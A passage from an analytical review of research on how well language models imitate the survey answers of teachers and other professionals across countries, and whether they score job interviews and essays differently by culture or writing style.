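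Earlier comparisons were much smaller. For *What Explains Teachers' Trust of AI in Education across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the audit's researchers, surveyed 508 teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. They defined trust as a teacher's willingness to accept vulnerability by making AI part of everyday teaching. Teachers who understood AI better and felt more confident about using it saw more benefits, had fewer concerns and trusted it more. Trust also differed between countries, but about 85 teachers per country is too few for reliable national averages.

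The OECD's *TALIS Teacher Questionnaire* contains ten statements about AI, five on benefits and five on risks:

| Benefits: AI… | Risks: AI… |
|---|---|
| helps teachers write or improve lesson plans | lets students pass off others' work as their own |
| lets teachers adapt material to students' abilities | makes recommendations that may be wrong or inappropriate |
| helps teachers support students individually | amplifies biases that reinforce students' misconceptions |
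| supports students with specific needs, such as second-language learners | endangers the privacy and security of student data |
| helps teachers automate administrative tasks | suggests unsuitable ways of teaching |

Teachers rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree") or chose "I don't know". Tao and colleagues averaged each teacher's five answers on benefits into one score and did the same for risks. A teacher who agreed with three statements about benefits and disagreed with two would score (3 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 2.6. Averaging makes sense because teachers who agreed with one statement in a set tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for benefits and 0.85 for risks.

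### Three national profiles

Teachers' views of AI differ widely between countries. According to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, about half of lower secondary teachers agree that AI helps with lesson plans. The share is 18 per cent in France, 31 per cent in Denmark and Finland, 87 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 91 per cent in Viet Nam. On average, about 70 per cent agree that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own, but only about 40 per cent agree that it may amplify biases or endanger students' data.

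Tao and colleagues describe three main profiles. Teachers in Viet Nam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan see large benefits and small risks. Those in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Canadian province of Alberta see relatively large benefits and large risks. Those in France, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden see smaller benefits and also worry about the risks.

These profiles partly follow how much teachers use AI and how much training they have had. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 75 per cent of teachers in Singapore use AI in their teaching and almost 76 per cent had recent training in it, compared with 14 and 9 per cent in France. In New Zealand, 69 per cent of teachers had used it, according to School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*. The caution in France and the Nordic countries extends to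 digital tools in general. The OECD found that fewer than half of teachers in France, Finland and Sweden think digital tools improve academic performance, while more than 95 per cent in Viet Nam do.

Some of the differences may come from how people answer surveys. The OECD warns that cultures differ in how moderate or extreme people's answers tend to be, which can make direct comparisons between countries misleading. A general habit of agreeing can't explain the Vietnamese profile, because it would raise both the risk and benefit scores. It could explain part of the English-speaking profile, where both scores are high.

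The samples from Alberta, New Zealand and Norway also didn't meet the survey's participation standard, so the teachers who answered may differ from those who didn't. Alberta and New Zealand are two of the four examples of the English-speaking profile. The other two, Australia and the United States, met the standard.

### How the researchers questioned the models

Tao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. They ran each model with reasoning set to high and again with it set to low or off. This setting controls whether and how much a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For Grok, they had to use two separate versions of the model, so a difference between them may have causes other than reasoning.

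The default prompt described the model as a primary or secondary school teacher answering a survey about AI in education, and presented all ten statements at once. The country prompt only added a country, as in "teacher from Sweden". Both were in English. The researchers collected ten answers to every prompt from each of the eight set-ups and averaged them.

The answers hardly varied when the researchers repeated a prompt. In six of the eight set-ups, at least seven of the ten statements got the same default answer every time. Presenting the statements one at a time also made no meaningful difference. Describing the teacher more narrowly, as someone who taught grades 6 to 9, changed the scores by less than 0.1 in every set-up except Grok with reasoning, where the change was 0.2. The mismatch between "primary or secondary" teachers in the prompt and mostly lower secondary teachers in the survey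 therefore can't explain the main findings.

### Default answers

All the models overstated the benefits that teachers see. Their default scores were close to or above the highest national average. Claude with high reasoning differed from the countries' scores by an average of 0.328 points, and Gemini without reasoning by 0.822. One point separates "disagree" from "agree", so Gemini's average error was more than four-fifths of the distance between those two answers.

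The results for risks were more mixed. GPT-5.2 scored higher than teachers in any country. Grok without reasoning matched the overall average, Gemini without reasoning came close to it, and the remaining models leaned towards the more worried countries. The models tended to describe a teacher who is both very enthusiastic and very worried about AI, a combination no country in the survey showed to the same degree.

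### Naming a country

If a model has learned how French teachers differ from Vietnamese ones, naming the country should bring its answers closer to the survey results. Each of the eight set-ups has one error for benefits and one for risks, giving 16 comparisons. Naming the country significantly reduced the error in four, increased it in four and had no clear effect in the other eight. The table shows the significant changes.

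| Model and setting | Measure | Error with no country | Error with country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | Benefits | 0.562 | 0.504 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Benefits | 0.822 | 0.696 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | Benefits | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Risks | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, high reasoning | Benefits | 0.328 | 0.379 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, high reasoning | Risks | 0.130 | 0.152 |
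| Claude 4.5 Haiku, low reasoning | Risks | 0.121 | 0.149 |
| Grok 4 Fast, high reasoning | Risks | 0.212 | 0.301 |

Even the improvements were small. The largest cut Gemini's error on benefits by about 15 per cent. Grok's improvement of 0.009 was consistent enough across countries to be statistically significant, but it is too small to matter. Gemini's answers moved closer to those of teachers in Japan, Singapore, Denmark, France and Norway, among others. The other models gave nearly the same benefit score for every country, and their risk scores varied much less than teachers' did.

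This compression may partly result from how the researchers collected the answers. In Denmark, 31 per cent of teachers agree that AI helps with lesson plans, but a model has to give one answer for all Danish teachers. If it gives the same answer in all ten runs, the average doesn't reflect their disagreement. The score is also coarse, since moving one of the five answers by one step changes it by 0.2. A model might represent Danish teachers as a little more sceptical than Spanish ones and still answer "agree" for both.

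Asking each model what percentage of a country's teachers would choose each answer would avoid this problem. In the study of Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese prompts described earlier, the researchers did something similar by asking for the replies of ten imagined people. But the coarse scores can't fully explain the other models' results, because Gemini answered in the same format and still distinguished between countries.

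### A constant guess as a yardstick

An error of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how much countries differ. Tao and colleagues plot the national averages but don't list them, though the model errors they report allow a rough estimate of the differences.

If a model gives every country the same score, and that score is higher than nearly all the national averages, its errors vary only because the national averages vary. The standard deviation of the errors is therefore about the same as that of the national averages.

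Claude, GPT-5.2 and Grok come close to this on benefits, where the standard deviations of their errors are between 0.22 and 0.24. The true spread between countries is probably slightly larger, about 0.25, because a few national averages seem to be higher than the models' scores. For risks, GPT-5.2's errors suggest a spread of about 0.13.

Someone who knew only the average across all 55 countries and guessed it for every country would have an average error no larger than the standard deviation. The error would usually be about four fifths of the standard deviation, or roughly 0.2 for benefits and 0.1 for risks.

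On benefits, every model did worse than the constant guess. The smallest error on benefits was Claude's 0.328, from a prompt that didn't name a country. On risks, the smallest errors when the prompt named a country were 0.105 for Grok without reasoning and 0.111 for Gemini without reasoning, about what the constant guess would achieve. Grok's accuracy on risks is therefore little evidence that it knows about individual countries, since its usual answer happened to be near the international average.

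The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the constant guess requires a survey result they may not have had. But a ministry that wants to know what its teachers think can look up the international average, and would do better with that than with any of these models.

### The right order at the wrong level

Gemini's results show why rank correlation matters as well as the size of the error. The table gives each set-up's average error and its rank correlation with the survey when the prompt named the country.

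| Model | Reasoning | Benefits: error | Benefits: rank correlation | Risks: error | Risks: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | 0.504 | 0.69 | 0.287 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0.696 | 0.71 | 0.111 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 0.388 | 0.21 | 0.402 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0.384 | 0.31 | 0.398 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | High | 0.379 | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.29 |
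| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Low | 0.378 | −0.13 | 0.149 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | High | 0.465 | 0.30 | 0.301 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 Fast | None | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.105 | 0.29 |

On benefits, Gemini without reasoning had the largest error of the eight set-ups but the highest rank correlation, while Claude with low reasoning had the smallest error and the lowest correlation. If asked which countries' teachers are keenest on AI, Gemini would give a useful answer, but Claude's would be nearly random.

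Most of Gemini's error was a constant overstatement. Subtracting 0.696 from all its scores would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with about 0.25 from guessing the same score for every country. The corrected scores would account for roughly half of the variation between countries, so Gemini's scores do reflect some of the differences in teachers' views.

A researcher with survey results for ten countries could estimate the correction from those and apply it to an eleventh. But they would have to re-estimate it for each model and setting, because the correction for the same model was only 0.504 with high reasoning.

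Several of the weaker correlations may be due to chance. The table contains 16 correlations, and only five are clearly above zero after a standard correction for running that many tests: Gemini's two on benefits, Gemini's on risks without reasoning, and GPT-5.2's two on risks. Where a model gave nearly the same score for every country, its ranking of them depends on tiny differences, such as one answer changing in a few of the ten runs.

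Gemini could also rank countries well without having learned anything from teachers. The order may be possible to guess from news about which governments promote AI in schools, or from a country's general attitude to technology. A useful comparison would be to rank the countries by the share of teachers who use AI, without using a language model. If that ranking did as well as Gemini's, Gemini's correlation of 0.7 would be less impressive.

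### Did reasoning help?

Reasoning didn't reliably improve the answers. It made no significant difference to the error on either measure for Claude and GPT-5.2. Grok did worse on both measures with reasoning, and its error on risks was 0.301, nearly three times its error without reasoning.

With high reasoning, Gemini's error fell from 0.696 to 0.504 on benefits but rose from 0.111 to 0.287 on risks. Its ranking of countries hardly changed on benefits and got worse on risks, so reasoning did not improve its estimates of how teachers differ between countries. Gemini had previously overstated the benefits and been about right on the risks, so reasoning seems to have made its answers more cautious about AI in general.

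Intermediate steps help with a math problem because each step follows from the last. But if a model has little information about teachers in Kazakhstan, it can't work out what they think by logic, and writing out more steps may only lead it to repeat familiar arguments about AI in schools.

### A lean towards English-speaking teachers?

American and Australian teachers see both large benefits and large risks in AI, and so do most of the models. Tao and colleagues present their results as extending earlier findings of cultural bias to professional judgments. The match looks like a bias towards English-speaking countries, but a model that overstated everything would also produce it.

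GPT-5.2 scored about 0.4 above the average country on both measures. The next table compares that position with those of three invented countries, whose scores are also relative to the average. Distances are measured in a straight line, as on the cultural map.

| Teachers in the invented country | Benefits | Risks | Distance from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen but worried | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.28 |
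| Keen and relaxed | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.82 |

The model's scores are almost three times as far from those of the cautious teachers as from those of the keen but worried ones. This would be true even if its high scores had nothing to do with what English-speaking teachers think.

The tendency to agree mentioned earlier may be one cause. It would fit GPT-5.2, which overstated benefits and risks by almost the same amount. A preference for options late in the list would have the same effect, because "strongly agree" comes after "disagree" in the questionnaire. In the earlier experiment, reversing the scale shifted answers by the equivalent of 0.6 points here, so averaging the two orders would change a score by 0.3, nearly as much as GPT-5.2's overstatement. That experiment used other models, and the audit did not reverse the scale, so the size of the effect in these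 models is unknown.

The statements themselves may also encourage agreement. Even people who like AI would find it hard to deny that it "makes recommendations that may not be appropriate or correct". A model that treats the statements as factual claims about the technology will agree with most of them. A teacher is more likely to answer from experience, and may disagree that AI helps with lesson plans because the plans it produced were useless.

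Neither a habit of agreeing nor a preference for late options explains every model's answers, though. Either habit should have raised the scores for both benefits and risks, but Gemini and Grok without reasoning overstated the benefits considerably and came close to the average on risks. These set-ups seem to overstate teachers' enthusiasm for AI, perhaps because public writing about AI in education is more positive than teachers' own opinions.

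The pattern also differs from the one that values surveys found. On the cultural map, the default answers of OpenAI's older GPT-4o were closest to those of people in Finland. But Finnish teachers are among the least convinced of AI's benefits, so a model with very high benefit scores is far from them and much closer to teachers in Viet Nam. GPT-4o was not part of the teacher audit, and its successor may have different values. Still, nobody could have predicted from the results on religion or sexuality which teachers the models would misrepresent most.

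The evidence that the models lean specifically towards English-speaking teachers is therefore weak. They are biased in effect, because they mislead someone asking about French teachers more than someone asking about Australian ones, but a general overstatement combined with compression can account for most of that difference. A better test would subtract each model's average overstatement and check whether the remaining errors are smaller for English-speaking countries than for other countries with equally typical views.

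### English prompts and missing opinions

Teachers answered TALIS in their own languages, while the models answered in English. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the effect of naming a country and contributed to the compression. A Vietnamese prompt might draw on text by Vietnamese teachers that an English prompt would not. But in the audit of personal dilemmas, the language of the prompt had almost no average effect once the prompt named the country, so translation alone may not change much.

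A more serious problem is that Tao and colleagues left "I don't know" answers out of the scores, so each national average represents only teachers who had an opinion. Many may not have had one. When the Pew Research Center asked 2,531 American teachers in autumn 2023 whether AI tools did more harm or more good in schools, 35 per cent were unsure, K-12 Dive reported. Another 32 per cent saw about equal amounts of each, 25 per cent saw more harm and 6 per cent saw more good.

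Leaving out unsure teachers probably makes the profession look more decided than it is. It may also make teachers look more favourable to AI, since those who have used it are more likely to have an opinion and may like it more. In that case, the models overstate AI's benefits by more than the comparison shows. The share of unsure teachers probably varies between countries too, and a good description of a country's teachers would include it.

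### Old opinions and small models

The teachers' answers were more than a year old when the researchers tested the models. The IEA, the educational research association that helps to run TALIS, says the main data were collected in 2024. Opinions have been changing quickly since. In the United States, the share of teachers who said that AI has the potential to transform teaching and learning rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Educators for Excellence's *Voices from the Classroom 2025* (2025).

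If teachers elsewhere also became more positive, the models may have overstated the benefits by less than the audit suggests. But that shift wouldn't explain why most models gave almost the same answers for every country, since the gap between teachers in France and Viet Nam is unlikely to have closed so quickly. It also wouldn't explain why the models overstated the risks, unless teachers had become more worried too.

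The meaning of the question may have changed too. TALIS defines AI broadly enough to include speech recognition and software that analyses students' results, so a teacher in 2024 could have had such tools in mind. A later model may take "AI" to mean chatbots like itself.

Three of the four models were also small, fast versions sold as cheaper alternatives to their developers' most capable models. A larger model might predict teachers' views more accurately in countries with little text online. But size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because GPT-5.2, the only one that wasn't small, had the largest error on risks and ranked countries much less accurately than Gemini on benefits.

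All four companies have since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on them. A repeat would need only 560 answers per set-up, because one prompt covers all ten statements and would be run ten times for each of the 55 countries and ten times for the default prompt.

If a newer model scores better, the reason may be that its training data includes the survey's results, which the OECD published in October 2025. That would still help someone who only wants the correct figure for French teachers. To find out whether a model can estimate unpublished opinions, researchers would need to ask teachers new questions and test the model before releasing the answers.

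## Can models stand in for members of other professions?

The problem extends beyond teachers. In comparisons with doctors, judges and security analysts, models often captured what most members of a profession would say, but were poor at showing where members disagree or depart from official standards. We mostly don't know whether these errors depend on a professional's country, because the studies either covered one country or did not compare countries.

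### Values by occupation

In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) placed models on the cultural map as earlier audits had, but their prompts named a job instead of a country. A typical prompt began "You are an average human being working as an accountant". They tested 234 occupations on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: two of Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

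Averaged over the five models, most answers stayed on the self-expression side of the map, many near Protestant Europe. Designers, counsellors and social workers were among the furthest towards self-expression. Audit, insurance and cybersecurity jobs moved towards the secular end, and pastors towards the traditional end. Police officers, judges and prosecutors were nearer the middle. Hardly any job came close to the African-Islamic countries.

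The study labels each job with the nearest group of countries, and it labels auditors "Confucian". This only means that the answers for auditors were secular and somewhat less self-expressive. A model could give such answers without associating auditing with East Asia. The jobs closest to Orthodox Europe also varied by model. They were mostly in prisons, policing and law for Gemma and GPT-OSS, but mostly in the building trades for Llama 3.3.

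No real accountants or nurses answered the questions, so the results show what models associate with jobs, but not whether those associations are wrong. ChatGPT also supplied the list of jobs and grouped them into fields. Values do differ between real occupations, and some of the shifts may be accurate. The World Values Survey records respondents' broad occupational group, so its data would allow a rough check of the shifts.

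### Where professionals disagree

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with 137 American primary-care doctors who had answered a survey in 2017. The survey described two patients with several health risks and asked how likely the doctor was to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, either in a 40-minute visit or with only five minutes to spare. Each model answered it as 137 imaginary doctors with the same mix of age, sex, experience and type of practice as the real ones.

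The models ranked the services much as the doctors did, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. When at least three quarters of the doctors agreed on whether to prioritise a service, the models matched them 94 per cent of the time. When the doctors were more evenly divided, the models matched them 21 per cent of the time. For example, 38 per cent of the doctors prioritised advice on diet, exercise and weight in the short visits, compared with 8.8 per cent of the imaginary ones.

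The prompt may have caused some of this uniformity. It instructed the models to base their clinical reasoning on the guidelines and standards of May 2017, and a model that followed this instruction would give much the same answer whichever doctor it was simulating.

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, about their centres' use of AI. Six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama versions, then answered the same questionnaire ten times in the role of each professional, using details such as the person's role and industry. The models' answers barely resembled the professionals' own. But the professionals also disagreed widely with one another, and nobody could predict much about an individual from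 a job title and an industry.

A fairer test is whether a model can estimate how a whole group answers. For this, the researchers used an earlier study of how 20 practitioners handle security alarms. The models got the rough shape of the answers right but gave too much weight to rare ones, which one of the study's two measures punishes heavily:

chi-square divergence = sum over all options of (model share − human share)² / human share

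Suppose a model overstates the share of practitioners who chose an option by 5 percentage points. If ten of the 20 practitioners chose it, the error adds 0.05² / 0.5, or 0.005. If only one did, the error adds 0.05² / 0.05, or 0.05, ten times as much. With so few people, a single practitioner can change the result considerably, so the poor scores on this measure are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Overweighting rare answers also overstates disagreement, although the same models tended towards moderate, generic answers when they played individuals.

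The third test covered eight annual industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. The models could identify the year they were meant to describe, but their answers did not follow the changes in the real responses. The answers matched the surveys no better for years before the models' training ended than for later years. Missing such changes would be a serious fault on a subject such as AI in schools, where American teachers' opinions changed a lot in a single year.

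### Official reasons and actual decisions

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. Across four versions of the case, precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or defiant. The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was defiant, and precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's attitude, much as 91 law students had done.

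Besides having the model decide the case itself, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. GPT-4o predicted 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The actual share of judges who upheld it ranged from 40 per cent, for a remorseful defendant whose conviction the precedent supported, to 100 per cent, for a defiant one in the same legal position. These percentages are rough, with about eight judges per version, but GPT-4o's predictions hardly changed between versions, so they contain no information about what sways judges.

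Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account when deciding. GPT-4o's response mentioned the defendant's good works after the war but dismissed them as irrelevant.

The judges' written reasons may explain why, since none mentioned sympathy even though it seems to have affected their decisions. A model that learns from published judgments learns the reasons judges give, which are not always the reasons they act on. Something similar may happen with other professions that publish a great deal. Medical guidelines describe what doctors should do, and Giarimpampa and colleagues noticed that models playing security analysts often defaulted to standard best practice. Teachers may rarely appear in the training text, but for judges and doctors the problem may be that the text describes professional standards better than what practitioners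 usually do.

More capable models could be worse stand-ins for human professionals. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports judicial experiments on newer models, scored by how often they reached the legally correct result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 per cent, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50 per cent and behaved more like human judges. A model that makes the same mistakes as judges may be better for predicting what a court will do, even though GPT-5 would be the better choice for a correct ruling.

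### Managers and other employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė audited 37 models using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees came from many sectors instead of one profession, but a third were managers. They had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. The researchers gave each model the profiles of 100 of them, then changed one detail at a time to see how far the model's answers moved. The table compares these shifts with the differences between real groups, both in standard deviations of people's answers.

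| Detail changed | Difference between real groups | Average shift in models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| University or secondary education | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Man or woman | none detected | 0.06 |

The education figure is shaky because only 15 employees had left education after secondary school. For management, though, the models' answers nearly always shifted in the right direction and by about the right amount, so they reflect fairly well how Lithuanian managers differ from their staff.

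The models did much worse on the relationships between answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula that predicts an employee's performance rating from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. The formula explained 28 per cent of the variation in ratings when it was fitted to other people's answers. When it was fitted to a model's answers instead, it did worse on average than guessing the mean rating for everyone, although four models matched the human figure. The researchers also checked for seven indirect relationships that were absent from the human data, in which one attitude affects another through a third, and found four of them in the models' combined answers.

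The audit's overall score gives 25 per cent of the weight to how often people chose each answer, 25 per cent to correlations between questions and 20 per cent to how consistently people answered related questions. Another 20 per cent depends on one indirect relationship, from attitudes through engagement to performance, and 10 per cent on differences between groups. The best model failed to beat a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that generates random answers with the frequencies and correlations found in real ones.

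That comparison reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, because the copula needed questionnaires from 163 other employees and the model needed none. When the indirect relationship and group differences were given more weight, the best model also beat the copula, 0.80 to 0.70. But a researcher with no survey could not have known which model to pick. Scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, and newer versions were not consistently better than older ones. Averaging the answers of all 37 models gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because it removed most of the differences between people.

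### Does the professional's country matter?

The doctors and judges were American, and the employees were Lithuanian. The six security professionals came from several countries, but Giarimpampa and colleagues did not compare them by nationality, and the group was too small for that. No study appears to have compared models with doctors, journalists, lawyers or managers from several countries, so teaching remains the only profession with a broad international test.

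In the Lithuanian audit, asking the questions in English instead of Lithuanian moved the models' average answers by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the same prompt did. The imaginary employees were Lithuanian in both versions, so their nationality did not cause the shift.

The best evidence on nationality comes from a study of the general public. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open-weight models the profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own on 42 questions across 30 countries. When a profile contained only age and gender, one model's country averages were unrelated to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, including education, income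 and whether the person was in work, did not consistently improve the results.

A prompt that names a job but no country may therefore leave out the most useful detail. Eren and colleagues' accountant, for example, could be in Oslo or Amman. However, Wang did not name people's occupations, which might matter more for questions about tax law or classroom software than for questions about trust in the police.

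As in the comparison with teachers, the model estimated the order of countries better than the level of their answers. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave less than a third of the model's error and was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Even the order depended on the layout of the answer scale. When the scale showed only numbers, the model ranked countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions whose numbering ran opposite to the wording. Labelling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this.

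### Should researchers use models in place of people?

The strongest practical argument for using models as stand-ins is that they save money and time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put the price of running their main test on all 37 models at about $90 to $160, while recruiting a few hundred employees can take months. Security analysts are especially hard to recruit because they are overworked and often can't discuss their jobs.

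There is also evidence that models can predict some results. Wang cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects found in 70 American survey experiments. Wang also cites a study by Park and colleagues in which models used interviews or earlier survey answers from real people to reproduce their answers. The models did this 82 to 86 per cent as consistently as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This method still requires questioning people first, so it extends a human sample rather than replacing it.

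In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the main case against using models as stand-ins for people. They argue that two faults follow from how models learn. First, text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "blind person" is often written by someone who is not blind, so the model learns how outsiders describe the group. Second, training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical view over its range of views.

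Researchers compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 Americans, some of whom answered as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by noting that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. Across the four models and six measures of similarity, the models' answers about life with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

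These were questions about identity, so the results may not carry over to jobs. Patients and novelists write a lot about nurses, but lawyers and doctors also write a lot from their own point of view, which should make the outsider's view less dominant. The flattening carries over better, since the imaginary doctors varied much less than the real ones. It also affects nationalities. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models prompted with a country gave much more concentrated answers than people do.

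Both sides accept some uses of models. Wang and colleagues concede that models may supplement people in pilot studies, and Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend them for testing questionnaires and suggesting hypotheses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider them good enough to indicate the direction of an effect before a real survey, which seems optimistic because their models produced four spurious relationships.

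If a model's answers show a relationship that doesn't exist, a later survey of real people will probably expose it, which limits the harm. An effect that the model misses is harder to discover. A researcher who piloted the war-crimes case on GPT-4o would have concluded that sympathy made no difference, and might never have asked the judges. If a ministry consults a model instead of surveying its teachers, nothing will correct either mistake.

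## Do models rate job applicants and students differently by culture?

When a model scores an interview or marks an essay, it does part of a professional's work, and its errors affect the person it assesses. It might penalise a way of speaking or writing that is common in one country, even when it has no information about where the person comes from. It might also penalise an applicant for Iraqi nationality or an Arab name, for example, when the application is otherwise identical to another. Deleting names and nationalities can prevent this second kind of penalty, but the model could still penalise the person's style.

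So far, researchers have found clearer penalties for style than for origin. Most of their experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

### Interviews from India and the UK

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded practice interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Each person answered five general questions, such as "Tell me about yourself", on video, and software transcribed the answers. The researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. They then told GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as recruiters and rate the 194 usable transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

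Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the UK ones on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores on these ratings ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones. GPT-4o also scored the Indian transcripts lower on self-promotion, but Gemini showed no significant difference there.

The study's test statistic counts how often the Indian transcript scores higher across all possible pairs of one Indian and one UK transcript, with ties counting as half. For GPT-4o's hireability scores, the count was 2,284.5 out of 9,405 pairs, or 24 per cent, where two equally rated groups would get 50 per cent. For Gemini's hireability scores, it was 20 per cent.

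This gap doesn't prove bias, because the two groups gave different answers and may have differed in how well they interviewed. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from the researchers' own university. The UK participants came from an online panel. All of them spoke English as their first language, and half were 30 or older. Older applicants usually have more work experience to describe, which might help explain why storytelling had one of the largest gaps. Speech recognition also tends to make more errors with non-Western accents, although a manual check of 30 per cent of the transcripts found that most errors involved names.

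Rao and colleagues used a regression to test whether the language of the answers explained the gap. It controlled for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and the share of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". The UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling. The researchers think this points to culturally conditioned preferences in the models. But the regression did not control for the substance of the answers, or for age and work experience.

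Human ratings would help separate bias from real differences in performance. If experienced recruiters from both countries rated the same transcripts and found a much smaller gap, the models would probably be adding a penalty of their own. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such ratings.

To test for a penalty based on names, they gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight names that varied in implied gender, caste and region, and had GPT-4o score every version. Caste and region made no significant difference. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, but neither held up in follow-up comparisons. This is good evidence that the names alone made little difference on average among Indian applicants. However, all the names were Indian, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would score an applicant lower with an Indian name than with a British one.

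### The same answer in a different style

Researchers can rule out differences in substance by rewriting the same answer in several styles. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in non-native phrasing, such as "2x is becoming 8". They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B mark all four versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English.

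Both models penalised all three styles in essays anyway. The table shows the average number of marks lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only one of the twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming showed a significant penalty. In that comparison, Qwen took 0.40 marks off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. So the models seem able to ignore style when an answer is clearly right. The experiment did not cover partly correct solutions, where style might matter more because a marker has to judge how much the student understood.

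Some of the essay penalty may reflect a real drop in quality, because turning a careful argument into slang can make it less precise. Jadhav and colleagues had human scores for each question, but no human markers scored the rewritten versions separately. The penalty for non-native phrasing is more convincing evidence of bias, since odd prepositions and articles don't necessarily weaken an argument. But the researchers wrote these versions themselves, and real second-language writing may differ from their imitation.

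People penalise non-native writing too. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), Japanese raters and six models rated emails by learners of Japanese lower than native speakers' rewrites of the same emails, especially for fluency, without being told who wrote them. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a paper on peer review, cites preliminary evidence that people rate identical scientific content lower when the English seems non-native. The models may therefore have learned a preference that many human readers share.

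Whether such a penalty is unfair depends on the task. A translation agency has good reason to mark down awkward phrasing, but a history teacher who has promised to mark only the argument does not. The models in the marking experiment were likewise told not to mark down phrasing, but they did so anyway.

### Second-language writers and human markers

Another way to look for bias is to compare a model's marks with human marks on real students' work. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on 480 other essays with human marks. The public data include only each essay's band (low, medium or high), not the examiners' exact marks.

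The model put 78 per cent of the essays in the same band as the examiners. Within each band, though, it scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It moved 48 per cent of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down a band, compared with 14 per cent of the German speakers'.

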